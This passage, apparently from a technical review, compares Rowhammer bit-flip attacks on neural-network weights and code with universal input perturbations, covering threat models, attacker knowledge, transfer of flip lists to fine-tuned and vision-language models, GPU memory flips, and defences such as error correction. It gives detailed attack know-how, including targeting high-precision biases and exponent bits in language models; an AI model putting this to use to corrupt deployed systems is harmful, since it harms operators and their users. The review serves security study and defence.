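Researchers can partly compare the strength of different kinds of input attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) covers distortions as different as artificial fog, snow and small pixel changes. It measures the strength of each one by the best accuracy a network can reach against it after training specifically to resist it. A certain amount of fog and a certain pixel change are equally strong if networks trained to resist each one reach the same best accuracy against it.

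This method would be hard to extend to bit flips, because it relies on training that makes a network more robust to the attack. Rakin and colleagues tried training a network with one flipped bit per batch of images, but it became no more robust, since others among its 93 million bits remained vulnerable. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that such training isn't meaningful for weight changes, because the attack and the training both act on the weights. It also notes that earlier research studied input and weight perturbations only separately.

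### Comparing each attack with random changes

One partial remedy is to compare each attack with a random change of the same size, which shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choices.

Chosen bit flips can do far more damage than random ones. In the 8-bit ResNet-18, 13 chosen flips lowered accuracy by 69.4 percentage points, while 100 random flips lowered it by about 0.6. About 12 or 13 of the random flips would have hit a weight's top bit, which is roughly as many flips as the whole attack used, so the attack's success depends on which weights it changes as well as on hitting top bits.

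Galil and colleagues found that even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently damage many of their ImageNet networks. Random sign flips also did little to their language models. Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy fell from 78% to 70% after 27 flips in its first five blocks. Qwen3-4B's fell from 86% to 80% after 100 flips, and Nemotron Nano's from 94% to 92%. The test had only 50 questions, so these drops amount to one to four extra mistakes.

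The attack chooses large weights and random flips mostly hit small ones, so the attack changes the weights more with the same number of sign flips. A stricter test would compare the attack with random flips that change the weights by the same total amount.

For universal perturbations, size is easier to match. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels CaffeNet assigned, while random noise of the same length changed 10%. They also tried a perturbation computed for one randomly chosen image, the sum of many such perturbations, and the average of all the images. At similar lengths, all three changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation, so its success can't come just from having structure that noise lacks.

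The bit-flip attack did over 100 times as much damage as random flips, and the universal perturbation did 8.5 times as much as noise, but these ratios don't show that the bit-flip attack is more severe. The first compares losses of accuracy and the second compares changed labels. The universal perturbation's ratio also couldn't have been higher than 10, because noise alone changed 10% of the labels. The bit-flip ratio depends on a loss from random flips so small that measuring it as 0.3 points instead of 0.6 would double the ratio.

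Even when two attacks are compared by the sizes needed for equal damage, the result depends on how size is measured. Noise that does as much damage as the universal perturbation is about ten times as large by Euclidean length and about 100 times as large by the sum of the squared changes.

The result also depends on which random changes the researcher allows, and a typical result may not show rare, severe losses of accuracy. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, up to 64 random flips left the median accuracy of most models almost unchanged. Yet random flips reduced DS-CNN, a small speech-recognition network, to chance accuracy in 33.4% of runs. DS-CNN keeps 9.7% of its parameter bits in a high-precision format, a larger share than the other image and speech networks tested, so random flips hit those sensitive bits more often.

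A large gap in damage between chosen and random changes shows that the network tolerates accidental errors of that size, and that the attacker's choices cause the damage. It doesn't show how hard those choices are to make, or whether a better attack exists. An attack can still be severe when the gap is small. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one chosen exponent flip reduced accuracy to 0%, and one random exponent flip reduced it to 6%. The gap was small because the model was so fragile that a random flip did almost as much damage as a chosen one.

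## What must the attacker know, and which inputs does the attack reach?

The severity of an attack depends on its threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and by how much. A pattern that ruins a classifier's accuracy in a test does no harm until an attacker can add it to the images a real system receives. Similarly, a list of bits that would damage accuracy if changed is useless to an attacker who can't change the victim's memory.

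### The parts of a threat model

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, the US standards agency. It divides attackers' goals into three kinds. An integrity violation makes a system give wrong results, an availability breakdown stops people from getting reliable service, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. A universal perturbation is an integrity violation. Hector and colleagues point out that bit flips that reduce a network to guessing violate integrity and also disrupt availability, because the network still answers but its answers are useless.

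An attacker may know the network's architecture (its layers and their sizes), its weights, and data similar to what it handles. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows all of this, and black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to query the model and read its answers. Anything in between is gray-box. White-box attacks are mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case, while NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical.

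Papers don't always use these labels in the same way. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024), in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, say that the attacker in their B3FA attack has no prior knowledge of the model. But the attacker begins by extracting the architecture and much of the weight data from the victim's machine, which makes the attack gray-box in NIST's terms. Extracting 90% of the weight data takes about twice as long as extracting 70%.

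Knowing a model's weights doesn't give an attacker the power to change them, and NIST lists such powers separately as capabilities. A universal perturbation requires control of the inputs, which NIST calls "testing data control". Bit flips are closest to "model control" but don't fit it well. NIST's examples of model control are planting hidden behaviour in a model and sending harmful updates while several parties train one together, and NIST leaves attacks on the computers that run models to traditional cybersecurity.

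The last part is the attack budget. Hector and colleagues note that papers on the standard bit-flip attack rarely state a maximum number of flips, so the hypothetical attacker can keep flipping bits until the network's accuracy falls to chance level.

| Part of the threat model | Fixed bit-flip sequence | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the network wrong on inputs in general | Make the network wrong on most inputs that carry the pattern |
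| Architecture | Needed | Needed for the strongest patterns, but a surrogate can replace it |
| Weights | Usually all, though some attacks need only part of them or none | Needed for the strongest patterns, but a surrogate can replace them |
| Data | Usually a small batch, though some attacks need none | Usually example images, though some attacks need none |
| Query access | Not needed | Needed only if the attacker learns from the victim's answers |
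| What the attacker changes | Bits in memory, usually from a program on the same machine | Inputs, before they reach the network |
| Budget | Number of flips, often unstated | Largest change to any pixel value |
| Inputs affected | All inputs to the damaged copy, until someone repairs or reloads it | Only inputs that the attacker can alter |

### How damage falls as knowledge shrinks

Bit-flip attacks work nearly as well without real data. *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) replaces the real images in Rakin and colleagues' search with synthetic ones made from the network itself. Many networks store the average and spread of the values that passed through each layer during training. *BDFA* starts with random noise and adjusts it until it produces similar averages and spreads, and until the network gives each image its randomly assigned label.

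With these images, four flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 75.96% to 13.94%. After 30 flips, its accuracy averaged 3.6% with synthetic images and 3.9% with real ones. Synthetic images worked less well on VGG16, where 30 flips left accuracy at 11.1% on CIFAR-100 and 24.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.8% and 11.5% with real images. The attacker still needs to know every weight, as in Galil and colleagues' sign-flip attack, which uses no data.

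Unknown weights are a bigger obstacle. In B3FA, the attacker knows only some of the weight bits and has no data. The attack fills in the unknown bits so that each weight is as close to zero as possible, which is a reasonable guess because most weights are small. It then flips the top bits of large weights in the parts of the network it ranks as most important. The table gives some results on CIFAR-100.

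| Network | Share of weight data known | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 80% | 20 | 69.84% | 8.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 20 | 69.84% | about 50% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 100 | 69.84% | about 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 20 | 75.96% | about 32% |
| ResNet-50 | 60% | 100 | 75.96% | about 40% |

On MobileNetV2, attackers could make up for missing knowledge by flipping more bits. An attacker who knew 60% of the weight data needed 100 flips to do as much damage as one who knew 80% did with 20. On ResNet-50, an attacker who knew 60% did less damage than one who knew 90%, even with five times as many flips. Ghavami and colleagues explain that a larger network has more unknown bits at the same percentage, so the attacker makes more wrong guesses.

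Ghavami and colleagues also tested Rakin and colleagues' search on the same ResNet-50. With 90% of the weight data, 100 flips lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, whereas B3FA lowered it by 44 points with 20 flips. The comparison was unequal, so it doesn't establish that a gradient search fails unless the attacker knows nearly everything. Ghavami and colleagues filled in the missing bits at random for the older search and used their better guesses only for B3FA. If 10% of the bits are unknown and random guesses get half of them wrong, about 5% of the weights have the wrong top bit. That would be over a million weights in ResNet-50, each wrong by more than the largest weight in its layer. The older search was probably computing gradients on a copy of the network that no longer worked, and it might have done much better with B3FA's guesses.

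B3FA did worse in a later test by other researchers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* gave it 90% of the weight bits and let it flip only bits that could be flipped in a simulated memory. B3FA reduced only one of six networks to guessing, and in at most 2% of runs.

The same paper introduces CoarseHammer, an attack that requires much less knowledge. The attacker needs the architecture but no weights, gradients or data. CoarseHammer targets a quantized network's high-precision parameters and can use a bit flip anywhere in them. When the researchers assumed that every chosen bit would flip, the attack reduced ten models to guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, within 32 flips for the image and speech networks and 64 for the language models.

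On four of the smaller networks, CoarseHammer's typical successful run needed 2 to 4 flips, while Rakin and colleagues' search needed 6 to 19 despite having access to all the weights. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore it, so the result suggests that the older search did not cover the most vulnerable parts of the network. An attacker who knew the weights and also targeted the high-precision parameters should do at least as well as CoarseHammer.

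*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tries to attack a model without access to its weights. The attacker uses a public language model to choose which bits to flip, then flips the bits at the same positions in a private model with the same architecture. One flip cut the accuracy of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions, from 39.5% to 23.5%, and 24 flips cut Mistral-7B's from 56.9% to 22.9%. Both final scores are slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

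Almalky and colleagues showed that flipping bits chosen with one set of questions also ruins a model's performance on others, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the victim uses the model for. But they report no test on a victim whose weights differ from the public model's, which is the situation the attack is meant for. They also assume that companies publish their models' architectures. That is true of open-weight models, but the makers of the leading closed models generally keep such details private.

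A defender can also try to make the attacker's knowledge less useful. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) inserts random dummy operations that move the vulnerable bits to new positions in memory, so an attacker who knows the original model flips more or less random bits. This works only if random flips are harmless, which is usually true of 8-bit weights but not of high-precision parameters. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* argues that CoarseHammer would get past this defence because the attack doesn't depend on exact bits, but the paper doesn't test this.

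Universal perturbations also weaken when the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, but a pattern computed on a surrogate with a different architecture can still lower the victim's accuracy somewhat. An attacker can't transfer a list of exact bit positions from one network to another like this.

### What outsiders can usually do

Few real attackers know as much as white-box research assumes. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% described a system where outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack on the inputs requires. A larger share, 34.6%, described a system where outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model.

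Many black-box attacks also need an unusual amount of access. Eight of the eleven that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of the respondents had a limit in that range. About 37% allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% allowed any number. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but couldn't see the results. A universal perturbation computed on a surrogate suits such a system because the attacker doesn't need the victim model's outputs.

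These percentages are rough. About a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the main questions about access, and the figures exclude what employees and customers could do. The survey didn't cover attacks on memory, so it gives no equivalent figure for bit flips. A bit-flip attacker usually needs to know the model and run a program on the victim's machine. *TFL* (2026), an attack that makes language models give chosen false answers to particular prompts, still assumes both.

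Most of the input attacks that investigators have found in the real world are simple. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had computed a perturbation. NIST also reports that people wore masks or wigs to fool a face-recognition service and claim unemployment benefits.

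*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes Apruzzese and colleagues' conclusion that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, and adds that outsiders normally can't query such systems. Both papers rely on Apruzzese and colleagues instead of searching for cases themselves, so the later date doesn't make the evidence more recent.

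The lack of known cases is even weaker evidence about bit flips. A model that suddenly fails because an attacker flipped bits looks much like one with faulty memory, and an operator who restarts it may erase traces of the attack.

Attackers also need a reason to choose these methods over easier ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) evaluates supposed real-world attacks based partly on whether the attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal. Someone who can corrupt a server's memory might find it simpler to crash the program. But a crash is obvious, whereas a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers could do harm for longer.

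### Which inputs each attack reaches

Once an attacker has flipped bits in a model's weights, every query passes through the damaged network, whoever sends it, so the attacker doesn't have to modify any inputs. The damage usually lasts until someone reloads the model from an intact file, and the attacker may be able to repeat the attack after that.

Further training can repair some of the damage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* tested networks that continued to train while the attacker flipped up to four bits in each pass through the data. A flipped value remained until a training update changed it. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in every run for four of the six networks, but in only 44% of runs for ResNet-50, which recovered enough between flips to avoid this in the rest.

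"Every query" means every query to the damaged copy. A large service may run the same model on many servers, and flips in one server's memory don't affect the others. Some attacks on code affect more models than flips in weights do. Yan and colleagues describe one that flips a single bit in a shared math library, disrupting every neural network that uses the library on that machine.

A universal perturbation affects only the inputs the attacker adds it to. An attacker who uploads altered pictures to a website reaches only those pictures, while one who can tamper with a camera's video feed could reach everything the camera records.

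Suppose a classifier has a clean accuracy of 80% and gets only 30% of attacked inputs right. If the attacker can add the pattern to 4% of inputs, overall accuracy is:

(96% × 80%) + (4% × 30%) = 76.8% + 1.2% = 78%

If bit flips instead lower the network's accuracy to 30%, they do so for all its inputs. Both attacks lower accuracy by 50 percentage points on the inputs they reach, but the perturbation lowers overall accuracy by only two points.

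### Combining reach with the chance of success

An attack may also fail. Bits may refuse to flip, for example, or a pattern may not transfer to the victim. A simple product takes this into account:

expected accuracy lost = *p* × *r* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack takes effect, *r* is the share of inputs it reaches, and *d* is the accuracy lost on those inputs, in percentage points.

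In the example, a perturbation that is certain to work has an expected accuracy drop of 1 × 0.04 × 50 = 2 points. For flips with only a 10% chance of working, the expected drop is 0.1 × 1 × 50 = 5 points. Flips are worse on average as long as their chance of working is above 4%.

The product also depends on how long the flips last. If the operator reloads the model after an hour, the flips reach about 1/24 of a day's queries, assuming steady traffic. They then lower the day's accuracy by 50 / 24 = 2.1 points, almost the same as a perturbation that reaches 4% of inputs all day. Flips in one of 25 servers that share the traffic equally would also reach 4% of queries. An operator would probably notice a fall from 80% to 30% across all inputs more easily than a fall to 78%, so the most destructive flips may not last the longest.

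These numbers are only an illustration, because researchers rarely know *p* or *r* for a real system. The product also ignores partial success, where only some of the flips take effect and cause part of the damage. The expected loss of 5 points may never actually occur, since the flips in the example lower accuracy by either 50 points or nothing.

The most important omission is that attackers can choose which inputs to alter. Suppose the classifier in the example looks for phishing pages, which make up 4% of the pages it checks, and correctly classifies 80% of both phishing and harmless pages. If the attackers add the pattern to all their pages, overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, but the share of phishing pages the classifier misses rises from 20% to 70%.

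## Does a list of bit flips still work on a changed model and in real memory?

Researchers usually measure a bit-flip attack in software, by flipping bits in the same copy of the model that they used to choose them. For the same list of bits to work against a real victim, the victim's weights must match that copy or, if they differ, the same positions must still matter. In experiments, damaging positions have often stayed damaging in related models. The attacker must also be able to flip those exact bits in the victim's memory, which rules out long lists on most memory, but not always short ones.

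### When the weights have changed

Operators often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), which can make a list of flips less effective. A weight may change sign, so that flipping its top bit pushes it in the opposite direction, or it may come to affect the output less. The usual search also chooses each flip with the earlier ones already in place, so one flip that stops working can weaken the rest.

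*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* calls a list of bit flips "stale" once the victim has fine-tuned the model. The researchers didn't test this, because they attacked the fine-tuned networks only with CoarseHammer, which uses no list of exact bits. But they did find that fine-tuning for 50 passes through the data changed at most 40.1% of the 8-bit weights. A weight's top bit changes only if the weight changes sign, so most top bits probably stayed the same.

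Almalky and colleagues claim the opposite, that the vulnerable positions in a language model stay the same after fine-tuning. But they never tested a model whose weights had changed. They show only that their method picks nearly the same positions with each of four public datasets.

### The same positions in a related model

Wang and colleagues ran a better test, using three language models and three vision-language models built on each. A vision-language model built this way keeps the language model's layout, but further training may change the weights. Wang and colleagues used five methods to choose 64 bits per language model, then flipped the bits one at a time at the same positions in the vision-language models, without searching again.

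The table gives the number of flips, out of 64, that caused an RAD of at least 0.5. "Size only" and "one run on noise" are Galil and colleagues' two methods. "Size and activity", Almalky and colleagues' method, multiplies a weight's size by the strength of the signals it receives. "Gradient search" is Rakin and colleagues' method. Ranges show the lowest and highest counts among the three vision-language models (VLMs).

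| Method | Llama-2-7B | VLMs built on Llama | Gemma-2-2B | VLMs built on Gemma | Mistral-7B | VLMs built on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One run on noise | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9–12 |
| Size and activity | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62–63 |
| Gradient search | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 44 | 33–46 |

The jump from 1 to 64 for AttentionBreaker on Llama is largely due to the switch from four-choice to open-ended questions, where guessing no longer limits the RAD.

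Perplexity gives a fairer comparison because Wang and colleagues measured it on the same text for both kinds of model. By this measure, nearly all the damage carried over. AttentionBreaker's flips raised perplexity to 1,000 or more in 61 of 64 cases for Llama and in 63 of 64 for each vision-language model built on it. They did so in 48 cases for Mistral and in 54 to 60 for each of its vision-language models.

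For the other methods, the totals don't show whether the same bits did the damage in both models, but some flips did lose their effect. The gradient search found 44 bits that at least halved Mistral's accuracy, but only 33 of its 64 bits did the same to one of the vision-language models.

The Gemma results are weak evidence about transfer. Four of the five methods found no damaging bits in Gemma, so there was no damage to transfer. The gradient search found three damaging bits in Gemma, and five or six of its bits were damaging in the vision-language models. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma may be more robust because its internal signals have fewer extreme values, but they haven't tested this.

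Wang and colleagues don't report how much the weights of the vision-language models differed from the originals, so their results can't show how much a model can change before a list of flips stops working. They also tested only single flips, and a list of 20 flips that depend on one another could be more fragile.

### Programs that share the same code

Flips outside the weights can carry over even between models with unrelated weights. A neural-network compiler turns a model into a standalone program whose code performs each layer's calculations. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025), flipped bits in the code of 16 such programs, but not in the weights. On average, about 2% of the code bits were vulnerable. For an image classifier, this meant that flipping any one of those bits alone reduced the model to guessing. A flip might, for example, make the program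 write a layer's results to the wrong place in memory.

Models with the same structure can share code even when their weights differ. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 separately on three datasets and compiled each version. The three programs had 8,091, 9,803 and 9,585 vulnerable bits, and 4,334 bit positions were vulnerable in all three. If the positions had been unrelated, only about eight would have coincided.

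For most of the structures tested, about half of the vulnerable bits were the same in versions trained on different data. In a quantized GoogLeNet, however, only 1,994 of the CIFAR-10 version's 11,588 vulnerable bits (17%) were also vulnerable in the versions trained on other data.

Chen and colleagues then used programs with known weights to predict vulnerable bits in a program whose weights they treated as unknown. About 70% of the predicted bits worked, compared with 2% of randomly chosen ones. When they attacked nine programs in real memory, they needed an average of 1.4 flips to reduce each one to roughly chance accuracy. This matches the average expected if each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4).

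The attacker has to match the victim's model structure, compiler and compiler settings. Turning off some of the compiler's optimizations increased the code of one ResNet-50 program from about 312,000 bits to 810,000, so the same bit position wouldn't correspond to the same instruction in both versions. The experiments covered only small image classifiers and one image generator, so they don't show how often code flips would transfer between compiled language models.

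### Exact flips in real memory

Rowhammer can flip only some of the cells in a memory chip, and a vulnerable cell usually flips in only one direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A list computed without considering the memory chip may therefore contain bits the attacker cannot flip.

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) demonstrated the first attack of this kind on quantized networks in real hardware. It searched only among bits that the memory could flip. Flipping 2 to 24 bits reduced 12 combinations of network and dataset to about chance accuracy or below.

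This restriction seems to have made the lists longer. An 8-bit ResNet-18 needed 24 flips, compared with 13 in Rakin and colleagues' simulation, and a ResNet-50 needed 23, compared with a median of 11. The comparison is rough because the searches also differed in other ways. Yao and colleagues warn that missing one flip could considerably weaken the attack, and they found that extra flips could restore some of the lost accuracy.

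Yao and colleagues also estimated the attack's effect on less vulnerable memory by repeating the search with random samples of 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the roughly 600,000 flippable bits in their memory. The accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 still fell to about chance with every sample. The attack failed on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 only at 0.1%, though ResNet-20 kept 15.75% accuracy at 1%, just above chance.

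ResNet-20 was probably harder to attack because its 270,000 weights fill only about 66 memory pages of 4,096 bytes each, which gives the attacker few places to look for a useful flip. In a simulation that ignored the memory's limits, 20 flips were enough to break it. A network that looks fragile in simulation can therefore be fairly safe in memory with few flippable cells.

### Eight flips on a graphics card

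Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They found eight flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

They tried four of the eight flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit of a weight, and average accuracy fell from 71.26% to 0.08% with one and 0.09% with the other, an RAD above 0.99. The other two changed fraction bits and left average accuracy at 71.24%.

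These figures are the worst of 50 tries for each network and flip, with the flip hitting a different weight each time. For one of the exponent flips, Lin and colleagues also report that the average RAD across the five networks rose from 20% after two tries to above 99% after eight.

The speed of this collapse fits Hong and colleagues' finding that roughly half of a floating-point network's parameters are vulnerable to a single flip. If each try had a 50% chance of hitting a vulnerable weight, all eight would miss only 0.4% of the time. But more tries help only if the flipped bit matters. The two fraction-bit flips had almost no effect in 50 tries.

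The eight flips on the same card could do little damage to 32-bit versions of the networks, because none of them lined up with a weight's top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search of the memory to find suitable flips.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier study. Four GPU types had between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. Several others, including the RTX 4090 and the A30, still showed none.

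Between the two studies, researchers became better at finding the A6000's weaknesses, while the card itself became no weaker. The absence of flips on other cards therefore reflects the methods tried so far and cannot establish that their memory is safe.

### When any flip in the right place will do

CoarseHammer avoids the need for exact bits by targeting a quantized network's few high-precision parameters. In image classifiers these are mainly biases, numbers that a layer adds to its weighted sums. A network with 8-bit weights often stores its biases as 32-bit integers. If the scale of a bias is *s*, flipping bit *k*, counted from zero at the lowest bit, changes its value by:

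change in the bias = ± *s* × 2^*k*

The size of this change doesn't depend on the value stored, so the attacker can expect a flip in a high bit to do damage without knowing any of the weights. Fine-tuning changes the values of the biases, but not their role or their 32-bit width.

The researchers compared the damage from bit flips in different tensors, which are blocks of parameters that a layer uses together. Across six image and speech networks, a random flip in the median bias tensor caused between 65 and 12,000 times as much squared change in the final scores as one in the median 8-bit weight tensor. In ResNet-18, a typical flip in a high-precision parameter altered 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than 10%, while a flip in an 8-bit weight altered 1% of them by that much.

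Random flips rarely reveal this weakness because the sensitive tensors hold so few of the parameter bits. The 8-bit tensors hold 90.3% to 99.8% of those bits in the six networks, and over 99.96% in the four language models tested.

Fine-tuning didn't remove the weakness. When the attacker kept flipping bits during fine-tuning, ResNet-18's mean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 16.4%, and ResNet-50's from 96.1% to 24.6%. These results don't show that accuracy would stay low if the flips stopped.

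Storing the weights in fewer bits didn't stop the attack either. In two networks with 4-bit or 6-bit weights, the attack still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs, because the biases remained at 32 bits.

The researchers also ran the attack on a real server with ordinary DDR4 memory. The median accuracy of all ten models fell below the guessing level or to within 2.2 percentage points of it.

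### The chance of finding a usable bit

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* includes a simple probability model that shows why accepting any flip in a target helps so much. A computer divides its memory into frames, here of 4,096 bytes, and each page of the model occupies one frame. The model uses five quantities:

- *m* is the number of frames available to the attacker, which is 262,144 for 1 GiB of memory.
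- *p* is the probability that any particular memory cell can flip.
- *r* is the number of exact bits on the attacker's list.
- *C* is the number of pages that contain target parameters.
- *L* is the total number of target bits in those pages.

Suppose first that the attacker needs to flip one exact bit. Each frame has only one cell at the right position, and that cell is flippable with probability *p*. The probability that at least one of the *m* frames has a flippable cell there is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, which is about *mp* when *mp* is small.

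Now suppose that the list has *r* exact bits, each on a different page. A frame can hold only one page, so the model divides the frames equally and each bit gets *m*/*r* of them. Each bit then has a probability of about *mp*/*r*, and all of them must succeed:

probability for *r* exact bits ≈ (*mp*/*r*)^*r*

If any target bit will do, each of the *C* pages gets *m*/*C* frames. A page with 1,000 target bits has 1,000 chances in every frame instead of one. Adding up the chances over all pages gives *mL*/*C*, and the attacker fails only if every one of them fails:

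probability for any target bit = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*mL*/*C*)

With 0.01 flippable bits per million, *p* is 10⁻⁸ and *mp* is 0.0026, so the chance of finding one exact bit in 1 GiB is about 0.26%. The chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ for 28 exact bits, the average number that Rakin and colleagues' search needed on one ResNet-20. The chance of finding at least one target bit is 94.8% or higher in each of the six image and speech networks. The network with the lowest chance has an average of about 1,130 target bits per page, or 3.4% of the page.

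Comparing 94.8% with 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ exaggerates CoarseHammer's advantage, because 94.8% is the chance that at least one flip lands, while 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ is the chance of landing every flip on a list that would reduce the network to guessing. In simulations of whole attacks on memory this resistant, CoarseHammer reduced the network to guessing in at most 84% of runs, and the rate varied by network.

The tiny probability also applies only to an attacker who chooses the list of bits before looking at the memory. Yao and colleagues' search selects only from bits that can flip, so it avoids this problem. It still never reduced accuracy to random guessing at this level of vulnerability, because the flips available in the 8-bit weights did too little damage.

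The result also depends heavily on the memory. The server in the real test had 37.4 flippable bits per million, 3,740 times as many as in the calculation above. The approximation *mp*/*r* doesn't work when flips are this common, so the table uses the full expression for 1 GiB, [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*m*/*r*)]^*r*.

| Exact bits needed | 0.01 flippable bits per million | 37.4 flippable bits per million |
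|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | over 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.0000017 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.009 |
| 28 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

On memory like the server's, an attacker could probably find matches for the one- and two-flip attacks that Guo, Galil and their colleagues describe, but not for a fixed list of 28. Reducing an attack from 28 flips to two can therefore turn an attack that would practically never work into one that usually would.

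### Are flippable cells independent?

Both formulas assume that every cell is equally likely to be flippable, regardless of its neighbours. The *GPUThor* measurements allow a rough check. If flips were independent, the number found in each card's memory would produce about 330 cases where two fall within the same 16 bytes. Lin and colleagues found 387. The small excess could reflect differences between memory banks, the separate sections of a chip, so the assumption seems reasonable at this scale.

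Yao and colleagues found that over 60% of the vulnerable pages in the memory they tested had at least two flippable cells. This figure alone doesn't show whether flippable cells cluster, because cells that occur independently would produce the same share if they averaged 1.6 per page.

The assumption is much less accurate across larger units. On one A5000 card, the number of double flips ranged from 40 in one bank to 137 in another, and some types of GPU showed no flips. Suppose half of all machines had no flippable cells and the other half had 0.02 per million. The average would be 0.01 per million, but the chance of finding a target bit on a random machine could not exceed 50%, however many target bits there were.

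Clustering of flippable cells within a machine would also reduce CoarseHammer's chance of success. If the cells always came in adjacent pairs, there would be half as many independent chances, and the lowest probability would fall from 94.8% to about 77%. Flip direction matters too, because a cell that can only change from 1 to 0 is no use if the target bit is already 0. If this also halved the number of usable cells, the probability would fall further, to about 52%.

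These corrections matter when estimating the risk to a particular machine, but a 52% chance is still far greater than the chance of matching a fixed list of 28 exact bits on the same memory.

### Error correction and the sensitive parameters

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair flips. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in each protected block and detects two, but three can go undetected. Lin and colleagues infer that the blocks on their cards are 16 bytes long.

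This protection should stop attacks that rely on isolated flips, including CoarseHammer, because it corrects a single flip whether or not the flip lands in a sensitive parameter. The *GPUHammer* experiments ran with it switched off. Lin and colleagues found that switching it on made machine-learning programs run 3–10% slower on the A6000. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory.

Error correction becomes less effective as flips become more common, because the number of double flips grows with the square of the flip rate. If cells flip independently, 0.01 flippable bits per million would give about 0.00005 double flips per GiB, so error correction would almost always be enough. At the A5000's rate of about 44 per million, the same calculation gives about 1,000 double flips per GiB.

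With error correction on, the A6000 still had 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that silently corrupted the data. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one shut down every program on the card until someone reset the card. Error correction therefore mostly replaced the risk of wrong answers with a risk of interrupted service.

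Software can also check or repair a model's parameters, but many defences cover only the 8-bit weights. One error-correcting scheme leaves the 32-bit biases unprotected. A method for reconstructing damaged weights assumes that biases are too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely, but CoarseHammer doesn't need that precision.

Limiting the size of each layer's output worked well for Hong and colleagues' floating-point AlexNet but did nothing against CoarseHammer in the six image and speech networks. Networks that calculate in 8-bit integers already limit their outputs to nearly the same range, and a damaged bias can push an output to the edge of that range for every input. Stricter limits on each channel reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on the other five networks.

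The high-precision parameters make up less than 0.04% of the parameter bits in the four language models, so keeping two extra copies of them would increase storage by less than 0.1%. The computer could then compare the three copies and use the value that at least two share. Alternatively, it could keep these parameters in the processor's own memory, which Rowhammer doesn't reach. The CoarseHammer experiments don't test either defence.

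Neither would protect the 8-bit weights, where AttentionBreaker found single bits that ruined Llama, Mistral and the models built on them. An attacker would again need to flip exact bits, but would likely find one or two that can be flipped in memory as vulnerable as the test server's.

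## How far can a reported severity figure be trusted?

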